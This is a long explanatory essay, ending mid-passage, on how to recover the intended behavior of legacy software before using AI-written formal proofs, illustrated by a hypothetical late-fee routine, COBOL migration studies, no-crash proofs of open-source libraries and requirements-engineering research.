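# Recovering the intended specification of a legacy system before AI proves it correct

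## What a proof about old software does and does not show

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program does what a precise written statement, called the specification, requires. The implementation is the existing program and its actual behavior. A test runs the program on inputs that somebody chose, whereas a proof covers every input that the specification permits. A computer checks each step of the proof. Engineers have produced such proofs for an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic library, mostly for software that they wrote with the proof in mind.

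Old software rarely comes with a specification of this kind. A legacy system is software still in use whose authors, documents or reasons for design are partly or wholly gone. Before anyone can prove such a system correct, someone or something has to work out its intended behavior and state it in a form a computer can check. The intended behavior is what the people responsible for the system wanted, or now want, it to do. The proof will not reveal a mistake made at this stage, because it shows only that the program matches the statement.

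### A late fee and its specification

A hypothetical billing routine takes an account's balance, the number of days the payment is late and a one-letter customer type, and returns the late fee.

```
late_fee(balance, days, type):
    if type = G       return 0.00
    if days <= 30     return 0.00
    fee := 1.5% of balance, cut to whole cents
    if fee > 25.00    return 25.00
    return fee
```

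An account incurs no fee unless it is more than 30 days late. After that, the fee is 1.5% of the balance with any fraction of a cent dropped, so a balance of 101.99 gives 1.52985 and the customer pays 1.52. The fee is capped at 25.00, which it reaches at a balance of 1,666.67. Customers of type G never pay the fee.

The company also has an old policy manual, in which the fee applies from day 30, so the code and the manual differ only for that day. For an ordinary customer who owes 1,000.00 and is exactly 30 days late, the fee is 0.00 under the code and 15.00 under the manual.

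A specification for a routine like this one usually has two main parts. The precondition must hold before the routine runs (here, neither the balance nor the number of days is negative). The postcondition is what the routine must then guarantee, for instance that the fee never exceeds 25.00. Both can also cover stored data, which matters when the routine writes the fee into a ledger as well as returning it. *Seeking Specifications* (Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson, 2025) defines preconditions as assumptions on a function's input and on the program's state beforehand, and postconditions as requirements on the output and on the state afterwards.

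Suppose a monthly job loops through every account, applying the routine and keeping a running total of the fees. Nobody can check the job separately for every possible number of accounts, so the person or program preparing the proof supplies an invariant, a condition that holds every time execution reaches a given point. Here, the invariant is that at the top of the loop, the total equals the sum of the fees for the accounts processed so far. If that is true before the first account, and each pass through the loop preserves it, then it is true at the end, however many accounts there are.

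A verifier is a tool that checks by proof that an implementation meets a specification for every permitted input. Some verifiers, such as the one built into the programming language Dafny, search for most of the proof automatically. Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle check a proof that a person or an AI system has written out in detail.

### Intent, implementation and specification

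Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, give the relation between these things a compact notation. R is the requirement, I the implementation and S the specification, and Beh(R), Beh(I) and Beh(S) are the behaviors that each of them allows. In their experiments R is a text in plain English. For a legacy system R is better understood as the intended behavior itself, which may sit in a manual, a contract, a statute or the memory of a retired clerk, or may survive nowhere in full. A faithful specification is one that allows exactly the intended behavior:

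Beh(S) = Beh(R)

The verifier makes a different comparison. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, write it out for a routine M with precondition P and postcondition Q. A successful verification establishes that

Q(x, M(x)) holds for every input x for which P(x) holds.

P and Q together make up the specification S, and M is the implementation I. The verifier checks I against S. R does not appear in the formula, so the proof does not check S against R. A longer proof, a better proof assistant or a more capable AI system to write the proof would not change this.

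There can also be a gap between the proof and the program. In *The proof is in the spec*, an essay for the verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss what happens when a language model rewrites a program as a mathematical model and the proof is about that model. If the rewriting dropped an error path, the proof still succeeds. Their remedy is a mechanical translation based on a defined meaning for every construct in the programming language. This is hard to do for old languages. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the practical barriers to verification, recounts a 1990s attempt to write such a definition for COBOL, the business language of many old government and financial systems. The researchers admitted that it applied to "40% of COBOL", since every vendor had added its own extensions.

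Even where the link to the program is sound, a wrong program can pass verification because the specification is faulty. Wang and colleagues point out that a faithful specification should pass when the implementation is correct and fail when it is wrong, because the failure exposes the bug. Much of the earlier work on generating specifications from code assumed that the code was correct and counted each pass as a success. The owner of a legacy system cannot assume that, because whether the code is correct is usually what the owner wants to find out.

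### Weak, vacuous and misled specifications

A weak specification allows wrong behavior. Silva and colleagues give an example from a public collection of verified programs, a routine that computes how many rungs a person must add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its postcondition required only that the answer not be negative, yet the collection had labeled the specification as strong. Their tool replaced the routine's body with a single instruction that sets the answer to 0, and the Dafny verifier accepted the replacement. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original routine returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

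Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it permits exactly one output for every admissible input, and weak if it permits more than one output for some input. The definition is practical because a tool can often check it without information about the program's purpose, but for the same reason, strength doesn't guarantee faithfulness. A rule copied line by line from the late-fee code permits exactly one fee for each account, so it is strong whatever the right answer for day 30 may be. A faithful specification can also be weak, because people sometimes leave a choice open on purpose, such as the order in which a report lists two accounts with equal balances.

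A specification that covers "every input for which P holds" is vacuous if no input satisfies P, because any program then meets it. Tolmach and Klaus reproduce an example from mathematics, in which researchers gave a translation tool the deliberately false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 9 × 5, or 45). The tool turned the step into a formal statement in which x was a natural number. No natural number makes 3^x equal to 5, so the premise was impossible and the false conclusion became provable. The same thing can happen in business software when someone combines two eligibility rules from different decades and no customer can satisfy both.

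A misled specification states a bug in the implementation as if it were required. Old systems are especially prone to this because the code is often the most complete record that remains. Granberry and colleagues warn that a specification drawn directly from code can formalize unintended behavior and so obscure bugs. They add that the users who are meant to catch the error may well miss it, because modern specification languages are about as intricate as programming languages. Their own trial went better than this warning suggests. They gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 a set of 50 C programs, and when the code was buggy, it almost always detected the problem and specified the intended behavior. But many of the programs were textbook exercises such as binary search and string reversal, whose purpose is described many times in any model's training data, unlike a company's rule about day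 30. Models have done worse on harder material, and misled specifications turn up regularly.

For the late fee, the four cases look like this if the manual is right.

| Specification | What it requires | Result for the existing code | Fee it permits for 1,000.00 at 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | No fee for type G or under 30 days; otherwise 1.5%, cut to whole cents and capped | Fails | 15.00 |
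| Weak | A fee between 0.00 and 25.00 | Passes | Anything from 0.00 to 25.00 |
| Vacuous | Any rule at all, for accounts both 0 days late and more than 30 days late | Passes | Anything, since no account qualifies |
| Misled | No fee for type G or up to and including 30 days; otherwise 1.5%, cut to whole cents and capped | Passes | 0.00 |

Of the four specifications, only the one whose proof fails is worth having. A project that measures progress by the number of successful proofs would discard it and keep any of the other three.

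### How a proof can succeed and miss the discrepancy

Suppose someone has the code but has never seen the manual, and asks an AI system for a specification. A careful reading of the code leads to the following.

- Precondition: balance ≥ 0 and days ≥ 0.
- Postcondition: if type = G or days ≤ 30, the fee is 0.00. Otherwise it is the smaller of 25.00 and 1.5% of the balance, cut to whole cents.

The verifier checks the routine path by path. For type G customers, and for any other customer at most 30 days late, the code returns 0.00 and the postcondition requires 0.00. On the remaining paths, the code returns the smaller of the computed percentage and 25.00, as the postcondition requires. Every step compares an expression with a copy of itself, so the proof succeeds immediately. The owner can then truthfully state that the routine meets its specification for every balance, number of days and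 customer type, but readers of that statement won't learn that, according to a manual, some customers should have paid on day 30.

If "days ≤ 30" in the postcondition is replaced with the manual's rule, "days < 30", the proof fails. Many verifiers will also produce a counterexample, such as the 1,000.00 account at 30 days. The two specifications differ only at 30 days, and only for customers outside type G with a balance of at least 0.67, the smallest balance on which the fee reaches one cent. A test suite with accounts at 10, 45 and 90 days would not detect the difference.

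The failed proof shows only that the code and the manual disagree. The company may have granted customers an extra day some years after it printed the manual, and changed the code to match. In that case the code is right, the specification copied from it is faithful, and code that met the specification based on the manual would have a bug. The code, the specification and the proof would be the same even if the extra day were a mistake. Only R would differ, so somebody has to find out about R by other means.

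The proof of the copied rule is still useful. It is an exact record of what the routine does today for every permitted input, which a team needs if it wants to move the routine to a new language without changing any bills. But it is not evidence that the bills are right.

### Cheap proofs, scarce statements

For decades, how to obtain a specification for old software mattered little in practice, because hardly anyone could afford the proof. The standard example, given in *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), is the seL4 microkernel, a small operating system core that consisted of 8,700 lines of C as of 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof in the Isabelle proof assistant, or half a person-day and 23 lines of proof for each line of C. For most systems, the bugs were expected to cost less than such a proof.

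On December 8, 2025, Kleppmann forecast that language models would change this calculation. He argued that proof writing suits them because their mistakes do no harm, since the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. He thought full automation was likely within a few years, and expected that the challenge would then "move to correctly defining the specification". He thought AI systems might help there too, by translating between formal and ordinary language, and that the risk of losing subtleties in translation was manageable. That last judgment is the doubtful part of the forecast, because there is no equivalent of a proof checker to catch a model's errors in translating somebody's intentions.

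The rest came true quickly. A June presentation from Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant, quotes Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Later in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a task that mathematicians had expected to take years. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem, presented proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

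People who work on verification have since turned their attention to the statement being proved. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, argue that the bottleneck has shifted from finding proofs to deciding what to prove, and Tolmach and Klaus reach a similar view from commercial practice. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) identifies the cost of writing specifications as the fundamental constraint on the use of formal verification. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes formalizing a cryptography paper. Most of the human labor went into the statements and definitions, which people had to review over dozens of rounds. For a full cryptographic protocol, people may have to audit a thousand lines of Lean by hand.

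Those reviewers had a paper to compare the statements with. For the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the intended statement was even clearer. A program confirmed that Claude had proved the theorem as already stated in Mathlib, Lean's community library, and mathematicians have agreed on what the theorem means for over 350 years. The late-fee routine has only an outdated manual and some code that contradicts it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* expects AI to help people formalize what they want from software, but adds that "we need to know what we want". With legacy code, the original developers have often left and taken that knowledge with them.

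It is hard to establish how many important systems are in this position, and the best official figures are only indirect evidence. For *Information Technology* (2025), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, asked 24 federal agencies to each name the three legacy systems they most needed to modernize, and they named 69. The 11 that GAO ranked as most in need were about 23 to 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight used outdated languages such as COBOL and assembly code. Two of the 11, aged 59 and 51, support tax processing at the Treasury and are written in languages that fewer and fewer people know. Agencies have had trouble finding staff with the skills for such systems, and some may have to pay a premium for them. At the tax service alone, GAO had counted about 259 legacy applications by January 2023. They were 25 to 64 years old and made up a third of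 the service's applications.

These figures measure age, language and upkeep. An old system may have excellent documents while a ten-year-old one has none, so the number of critical systems without a usable statement of what they were meant to do is still a guess. GAO says even the extent of legacy technology in the federal government is unknown.

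## Choosing which claim to prove

The owner of an old system can prove something about it before anyone has recovered everything it was meant to do. For example, the owner can seek a proof that a billing program doesn't crash without knowing what the program is for. A bank moving its ledger from COBOL to Java may ask only for proof that the new program produces the same figures as the old one. Other rules are written in public documents, such as the definition of a file format, which survive even if the developers left no notes. The most demanding claim is that the system does everything it was meant to do, and proving it requires someone to find out what the system was meant to do.

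I have listed these claims roughly in order of how much intent they need.

 A project that picks the easiest one gets its proof soonest and learns the least about whether the system is right.

### No crash on any input

The October proofs by Anthropic and the company Theorem make a general safety claim, and they began as fuzz tests. A fuzzer feeds a program enormous numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and watches for crashes. A library can't run by itself, so developers write a small driver program that passes any string of bytes to some of the library's functions. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such drivers continuously for open-source software. Each driver amounts to a modest specification, since the person who wrote it expected the library to handle any input without crashing.

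Anthropic and Theorem turned that expectation into a theorem in four steps.

1. They took each driver and its library as a single compiled program for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple instruction set.
2. They modeled how the processor and the Linux operating system behave while the program runs. In the model, the program has one thread and a fixed amount of memory.
3. They stated the expected outcome of the fuzz test as a property of the compiled program.
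4. Claude wrote a proof in the language of the proof assistant Rocq, and Rocq's kernel, the small core that checks each step, accepted or rejected it.

The property has the same form for every driver:

For every input x shorter than 64 MB, running the program on x ends in a normal exit.

A normal exit rules out crashes, failed assertions (checks that developers write into the code) and memory errors, such as writing past the end of a reserved block, which attackers can often exploit. The length limit is the precondition and the normal exit is the postcondition. More than 10^150,000,000 inputs satisfy the precondition, so no fuzzer can try them all.

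The team proved the property for 239 drivers in 123 libraries within a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions took around 600,000 lines, three times the length of the seL4 proof. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

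Supporters of such proofs point to the limits of testing. Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded a verification company, said in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that the main difference between testing and proof is "how do you know when you're done". Testing and scanning tools find plenty of problems, but their users never know whether one more remains. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI makes proofs cheap enough, defenders could prove that vulnerabilities are absent instead of racing to patch each new one.

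This approach also suits legacy systems because the same one-sentence specification applies to all 239 drivers. People can examine it carefully once, and nobody has to reconstruct what an XML parser's developers intended in 1998. Whoever writes the specification is hard to mislead, because it contains nothing specific to the program.

The guarantee for the 123 libraries covers only what the drivers call, so a function that no driver reaches has no proof. It also leaves out threads, faulty hardware and dynamic linking, the common practice of loading shared libraries when a program starts. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the theorem applies to the fixed code, not to the old copy that a company may still be running. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes and the specifications of targets it could not prove, and has invited others to check the work.

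Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips, which the proofs don't cover, as Anthropic acknowledges. They also use glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, whereas the proofs used the simpler musl. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to close part of this gap. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 began the project in mid-September. By the end of October they had a proof in Lean about a complete x86 program linked with glibc, covering its execution from when Linux starts it until it exits.

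The difference in difficulty is considerable. Before a simple C program reaches its own first line, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. The string comparison function that glibc selected for the team's processor has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, while musl's version compiled for RISC-V has 14, including 4 jumps.

Zellic proved that every run that reaches the program's main routine ends in a specified way. The theorem allows a crash during glibc's start-up but restricts what the program may do before crashing. It also assumes the particular processor of the team's development machine, a kernel that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no outside interference. The program is still single-threaded and statically linked. Zellic's work models the machines people use more closely than Anthropic's does, but Zellic has published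 proofs about far fewer programs.

Both teams worked on compiled code, and Leip gives two reasons for this: a proof about the compiled program doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, and the approach works for any source language. The second reason should interest owners of COBOL systems, because they wouldn't have to define the meaning of every vendor's dialect. They would instead need a model of the mainframe's processor and operating system, which neither project has built.

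A safety proof misses wrong answers that a program returns without failing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work, and notes that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. In testing, an oracle is anything a tester can use to judge whether a result is right. A crash serves as an oracle for nearly every program, but there is no equivalent signal when a company charges the wrong fee.

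Assertions ease this limit slightly. If a developer wrote an assertion that no fee may exceed 25.00, proving that no assertion fails also proves that cap. But the assertion states the developer's understanding of the intended rule, so if the developer misremembered the rule, the proof establishes the wrong cap.

### The same behavior as the old system

A company that replaces an old program usually wants the new one to behave as the old one did. The common way to check is parity testing, in which a team runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the results. For each input w in a finite set of tests, the team checks that

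Φ(old(w)) = Φ(new(w))

where Φ picks out the behavior that the team has decided to compare, perhaps the output files and final balances but not the running time. An equivalence proof establishes the equation for every permitted input. The intended behavior appears in neither version, because the old program has taken its place. The only intent anyone has to supply is the choice of Φ.

Old COBOL programs often come with little test data, so much of the work in parity testing is finding inputs that exercise the code. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding them, called the Locksmith Loop, which was developed at American Express. A conventional tool translates the COBOL program into Java, and both versions run on ordinary computers with stand-ins for their files and databases. Six search algorithms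 then look for inputs that take the COBOL program down new branches (a branch is one outcome of a decision such as an IF). When two rounds in a row find nothing new, an AI agent proposes an edit that lets the program reach code the search could not. The loop makes the corresponding edit to both programs and keeps it only if it opens new branches and the programs still agree. Agreement means that they enter the same blocks of code, perform the same outside operations in the same order and finish with the same values.

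The team tried the loop on three programs. It reached 96.8% of the branches in a 430-line open-source program and 74.0% in a 924-line open-source program. On an internal, production-like program of 4,114 lines, it reached 91.90% of the branches (397 of 432), and the Java version matched the COBOL in all 166 test runs. That is a good result without customer data to test on. But 105 of those runs came from the phase in which the agent edits both programs, so much of the agreement is between altered copies rather than the programs as the company would run them.

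Agreement on every test is also limited evidence that two versions of a program behave the same way. In a follow-up experiment, *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026) generated 849 tests for a program of 33,429 lines, reaching 78.1% of its branches. The work exposed 61 defects in the Java version, and after repairs the two versions agreed on all 849 tests. The researchers then planted 450 defects, each in its own copy of the Java program, and the tests caught 214 of them (47.6%).

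The kind of defect made a great difference. The figures below count only defects in code that the tests reached.

| Planted defect | Reached | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted write to a file | 43 | 43 |
| Deleted call to another block of code | 40 | 40 |
| Altered comparison, such as ≤ for < | 43 | 22 |
| "And" swapped with "or" | 45 | 13 |
| Changed precision or rounding | 35 | 0 |

Almost any test will reveal a deleted write, because it leaves a gap in the output. An altered comparison may change the result for only one value, and the tests rarely included boundary values. Of the 32 escaped defects that the researchers examined, 6 did not change the program's behavior, and revealing the other 26 required inputs that none of the relevant tests had. This is a problem for billing software, because errors such as starting a late fee a day early or rounding up a fraction of a cent belong to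 the groups of defects that the tests caught half the time or never.

Scientific software poses a similar problem. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* describes the migration of 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++ for a European energy operator. The program simulates underground reservoirs and had no test suite. Before translating anything, Mistral built a way to save the Fortran program's state at chosen points and compare it with the C++ program's. The client's engineers picked the intermediate values that mattered most, so Φ reflected some expert judgment about what the simulator was for.

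Mistral needed three attempts to find a workable division of labor. First, agents worked alone for a week, one for each subroutine, and produced code that functioned but looked like Fortran in C++ syntax. Teams of agents with separate roles then wrote better code, but got stuck on bugs with nobody to help. On the third attempt, a person successfully ran a team of coding, testing and reviewing agents, module by module. The better code was harder to check because the agents had reorganized it, so reviewers couldn't match it to the original line by line. They had to rely mostly on comparing numbers.

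Models are getting better at the translation itself. *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) reported on October 21 that OpenAI's newest models mostly passed its COBOL migration tests and made substantial gains on the company's coding benchmarks in COBOL, Fortran and other languages with little training data. Smith regards translation as half the job, and preserving business rules, exact arithmetic and production behavior as the real test. The planted-defect experiment supports this view, since the parity tests caught none of the defects in exact arithmetic.

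An equivalence proof would cover the inputs that the tests miss. In 1998, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed proving each translation correct after it is made, which they called translation validation. For a rounding rule, the proof would have to show that the COBOL and Java arithmetic give the same cents for every balance. Ferenczi and colleagues chose testing because they could show that it was feasible on a program of 33,429 lines. That choice may change if proofs take less work, but someone would still have to define precisely what the COBOL program does.

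Developers have already used equivalence proofs on smaller pieces of code. The team at category.xyz, which works on the Monad blockchain, first proved a property of a mathematical model of its balance checks, and later proved that the C++ function was equivalent to the model. Anthropic's October work included a related case, an interpreter for part of the Python language. According to OpenNET, the team proved that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation, and also ran both on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining programs, roughly 850, were all known edge cases. If the proof is sound, the interpreter follows the semantics as written, so the differences come from the written semantics or from behavior outside the proof's scope.

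The best argument for copying the old system's bugs into its replacement is Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright. It holds that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behavior, whatever the documentation promises. For example, another department may have written a report that corrects for a known rounding error, and fixing the error would break the report. In their July paper, Ferenczi and colleagues call such cases "broken-as-usual", meaning behavior that never met the original definition of the product but became part of it over time. The engineers add that it is simpler to reproduce everything first and improve it afterward, because the people who maintain the new program would have to investigate every departure from the old one.

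Critics of this approach reply that the improvement may never come, because once the old program is gone and the new one is certified as equivalent, a mistake looks like a requirement and the next team will protect it. Hyrum's law is also only that people depend on a behavior, not that they have a right to it. A customer whom the system overcharges each month would not want the company to preserve the error. Ferenczi and colleagues accept the underlying point. They describe the old program as a standard of compatibility, not of meaning, and say that anyone who wants correctness must bring in a specification from outside.

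Copying the old behavior first and correcting it later is still the safer order, provided the team writes down each suspicious behavior it finds. A migration is often the last time anyone reads the old code closely. If the team records only that the two programs agree, people who later ask about a strange rule will have less information than the migration team had.

### Agreement with a published standard

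Some old programs implement an external standard. OpenNET reports that Anthropic's October work included a proof that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950. RFCs are public documents that define how internet software should behave, and this one defines a format for compressed data. For example, it requires the first two bytes, read as a single number, to be a multiple of 31, and it requires a checksum at the end so that the receiver can detect damage.

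A published standard is the most convenient statement of intent for a verifier. It is independent of the code, so a disagreement between the two can reveal a bug in the code, and the people who wrote its rules settled them in public. Everyone has a reason to follow it because other programs must read the same files. One careful formal version of a standard can serve for every program that claims to implement it, just as one sentence served for all 239 drivers.

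Someone still has to translate the document. The blog ImperialViolet (2026) says that the RFC for Zstandard, a newer compression format, contains everything needed to write a decompressor but is "quite terse". A terse text leaves more for the translator to work out, and a language model trained on several popular implementations may fill the gaps with what those implementations do instead of what the standard requires.

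A standard also covers only its own subject. A compression format defines which data are valid, but it may not limit how much memory a decompressor should use on a maliciously crafted file. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib. The fuzzing found two bugs outside the boundary of the proofs, according to the passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026). One was in the Lean runtime, which the proofs assumed was correct. The other let an attacker halt the program because nobody had written a specification that ruled this out.

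In business systems, the nearest thing to an RFC may be a statute, a tax table or the rules of a payment network. These can settle individual calculations, but the program's remaining rules are the company's own. A payroll system might follow the published tax rates exactly and still apply the wrong overtime policy. The date matters too, because the law may have changed since the program's developers wrote it.

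### Everything the system was meant to do

Most owners start by asking whether the system is right, and only a claim about its full intended behavior answers that question. Such a claim can catch a logic bug that doesn't cause a crash, appears in both the old and new programs, and isn't covered by any public standard. Its supporters can also point out that the work is useful before any proof is finished, because writing down what a system should do forces people to notice what they don't know.

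The developers at category.xyz wanted to prove fee solvency, roughly the property that the accounts involved can pay their transaction fees. They started with only a design document, before any code existed. Within a few weeks, while modeling the design and attempting the proof, they found their first bug, a balance check that considered only the sender. Neither a safety proof nor a comparison with existing code could have found it, because there was no code yet to run.

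Tolmach and Klaus discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked the model Opus 5.5 to formalize an existing software kit in Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this good news, because formalizing code makes both people and models state their assumptions. But they say such a run does not yet establish whether the code is correct. The model looked for problems, which is different from having a complete account of what the kit should do.

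The hard part of proving the full claim is writing that complete account. For the late fee, it would have to specify the starting day, how type G customers are treated and what happens to fractions of a cent. A real billing system may have thousands of such rules, some of which nobody has thought about in decades. If the specification omits a rule, the code can break that rule without making the proof fail, and no tool can list the omissions.

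A project can instead prove a few important properties. Fee solvency is one, and according to the paper on it, many others are worth proving. A manager who knows nothing about day 30 might take only a minute to confirm another, "No customer pays more than 25.00 in late fees." Such properties are weak specifications, but they are useful if the proof report names the property proved instead of just calling the system verified.

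Searching for logic bugs with language models costs less than proving a claim. Anthropic's December study tried four ways of doing this, and the simplest worked best. An owner can therefore start looking for violations of intent well before a specification is ready. The search has the weakness Barrett described, because its results don't show when to stop.

### Day 30 under each claim

The late-fee routine charges nothing at exactly 30 days, but according to the old manual the fee starts on that day. The four claims differ greatly in how they account for this discrepancy.

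| Claim | What someone must supply | Result | Effect on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | Almost nothing | The routine passes | None, since both rules run safely |
| Same as the old system | Which outputs to compare | A faithful copy passes | The new program also charges 0.00 |
| Published standard | The standard, in formal terms | Depends on the standard | Settled only if the standard covers the starting day |
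| Full intended behavior | The rule the company wants | The routine fails if the manual is right | The proof attempt exposes the conflict |

Trying to prove equivalence could reveal the discrepancy by accident if a programmer wrote the new routine from the manual instead of the old code. The proof would fail on the 1,000.00 account at 30 days, and parity tests might reveal the difference too. But teams usually respond to a mismatch by changing the new program until it matches the old one. The team would therefore change 15.00 to 0.00 and record a fixed defect, removing the one piece of evidence that the old code might be wrong.

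A standard could instead favor the code. If a state law forbade late fees until a payment was more than 30 days overdue, the code would comply and the manual's rule would be illegal. A law that only capped the fee at 25.00 would leave both readings open, and a proof that the code obeys the cap would succeed without showing whether a fee is due on day 30.

Even the full claim reveals the conflict only if its specification comes from outside the code, because the routine would satisfy any rule copied from the code.

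### A rule for choosing

For each part of a system, the sensible claim to prove is the strongest one that someone can justify without pointing to the code. The exception is the claim that behavior stays the same, which uses the existing code as its reference by design. That claim is the right choice when the owner has decided to keep the present behavior for now.

General safety is worth proving wherever the tools can handle the program, because it requires little agreement about the program's purpose. If the owner is replacing the system, an equivalence proof (or, failing that, parity tests with many boundary values) can protect users from accidental changes. The owner can record rules that look wrong in a separate list. Where a statute or technical standard applies, its text should take precedence over the code as the source of the specification. The full claim is worth proving for parts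 where a wrong answer would have serious consequences and the owner can still learn the right answer from people or documents.

For the late fee, this would mean proving that the routine never crashes, proving that its replacement produces the same bills, and checking any legal limit against the law. The company could honestly report these results while the day 30 question remained open, but it would need evidence beyond the code and an outdated manual before it could say that the fee is correct.

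## Collecting evidence of what the system was meant to do

The late-fee code can't show whether anyone meant day 30 to be free of charge, so the evidence has to come from sources such as letters, test files, complaints or people who remember the decision. Some of it may never have been written down. Research in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system should do and why, explains well how this knowledge gets lost.

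### The program and the world around it

In "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separated statements about a program from statements about the world it works in. Zave recalls feeling that nobody could write meaningful specifications without a better understanding of how requirements turn into them. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* uses their paper to define the environment as the part of the real world that matters to the project, and the machine as the computer-based system that the project builds and connects to that environment.

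A requirement describes what people want to be true in the environment. An assumption, which Zave and Jackson call domain knowledge, describes what is true there whatever the machine does. A specification describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the environment, using only things it can sense or control. They fit together like this:

K, S ⊢ R

If the assumptions K hold and the machine meets the specification S, then the requirement R must follow. (R is wider here than in the notation of Wang and colleagues, where it stood for the behavior that people want from the program itself.)

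Suppose the company requires that government offices never pay late fees, and the specification is that the fee is 0.00 when the type is G. The specification matches the requirement only on the assumption that clerks give type G to every government office and to nobody else. The program can't check this. If a clerk enters a golf club as type G, the program still meets its specification and any proof about it still holds, but the club never pays a late fee.

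*From Worlds to Machines*, by Axel van Lamsweerde, illustrates Jackson's ideas with a car's handbrake control system. A simple version of the example shows how a false assumption can cause physical harm. The driver wants the brake to release when the car is about to move off. No sensor can detect what a driver wants, so the software might release the brake whenever the engine speeds up. That works as long as only the accelerator pedal speeds up the engine. If the air conditioner does too, the software may meet its specification and still release the brake while the car stands empty on a hill.

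So a careful reading of the code recovers the specification at best. The requirement and the assumptions concern customers, clerks and hills, and the code contains only faint traces of them, such as a variable called "type". Part of K may reappear in a formal specification as a precondition, but only if somebody knows it belongs there.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

In 1993, Robyn Lutz published a study of how such gaps led to software errors in two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) summarizes the study. It covered 87 errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo that engineers had found during integration and system testing and that had potentially significant or catastrophic effects. For each one, Lutz looked for the fault in the program, the human error that led to it, and the flaw in the development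 process that made the human error likely.

In about half of the faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software performed a function incorrectly. In others, it omitted an operation, often a check that its input was reasonable, or interacted wrongly with another component. In a fourth group, a condition or limit had the wrong value. These errors were especially dangerous, and 73% were safety-related. If the code is wrong about day 30, it has a fault of this kind.

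The interface faults came mostly from poor communication between teams, such as software developers and systems engineers. The main human error behind the other faults was misunderstanding the requirements, and in nearly half of the safety-related cases of this kind, a requirement was missing. Safety-related functional faults were also more than twice as likely as other functional faults to come from imprecise or unsystematic specifications.

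The study covers two spacecraft and only the errors that late testing caught, so the percentages may not apply to a billing system. Later evidence from spaceflight supports its main point. NASA (2013) describes a review in which engineers traced most of 130 root causes to inadequate understanding of a function or interface, not to coding errors. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) attributes 40% of the errors in historic spaceflight incidents to absent code, which includes missing requirements and unanticipated situations.

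The original requirements document of a legacy system is likely to be incomplete, even if every page has survived, because teams keep discovering requirements after deployment. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) shows this using anomaly reports from eight spacecraft projects. A complaint or incident report from a system's tenth year may contain a rule that its designers never thought of.

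### Ariane 5 and an assumption about another rocket

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its flight path about 37 seconds after its main engine began to ignite, then broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One function aligned the system before launch, and its results meant nothing after liftoff. On Ariane 4 it still kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. More than ten years earlier, engineers had wanted to be able to stop the countdown in its last seconds and restart it without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept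 it so that the two rockets would have common software.

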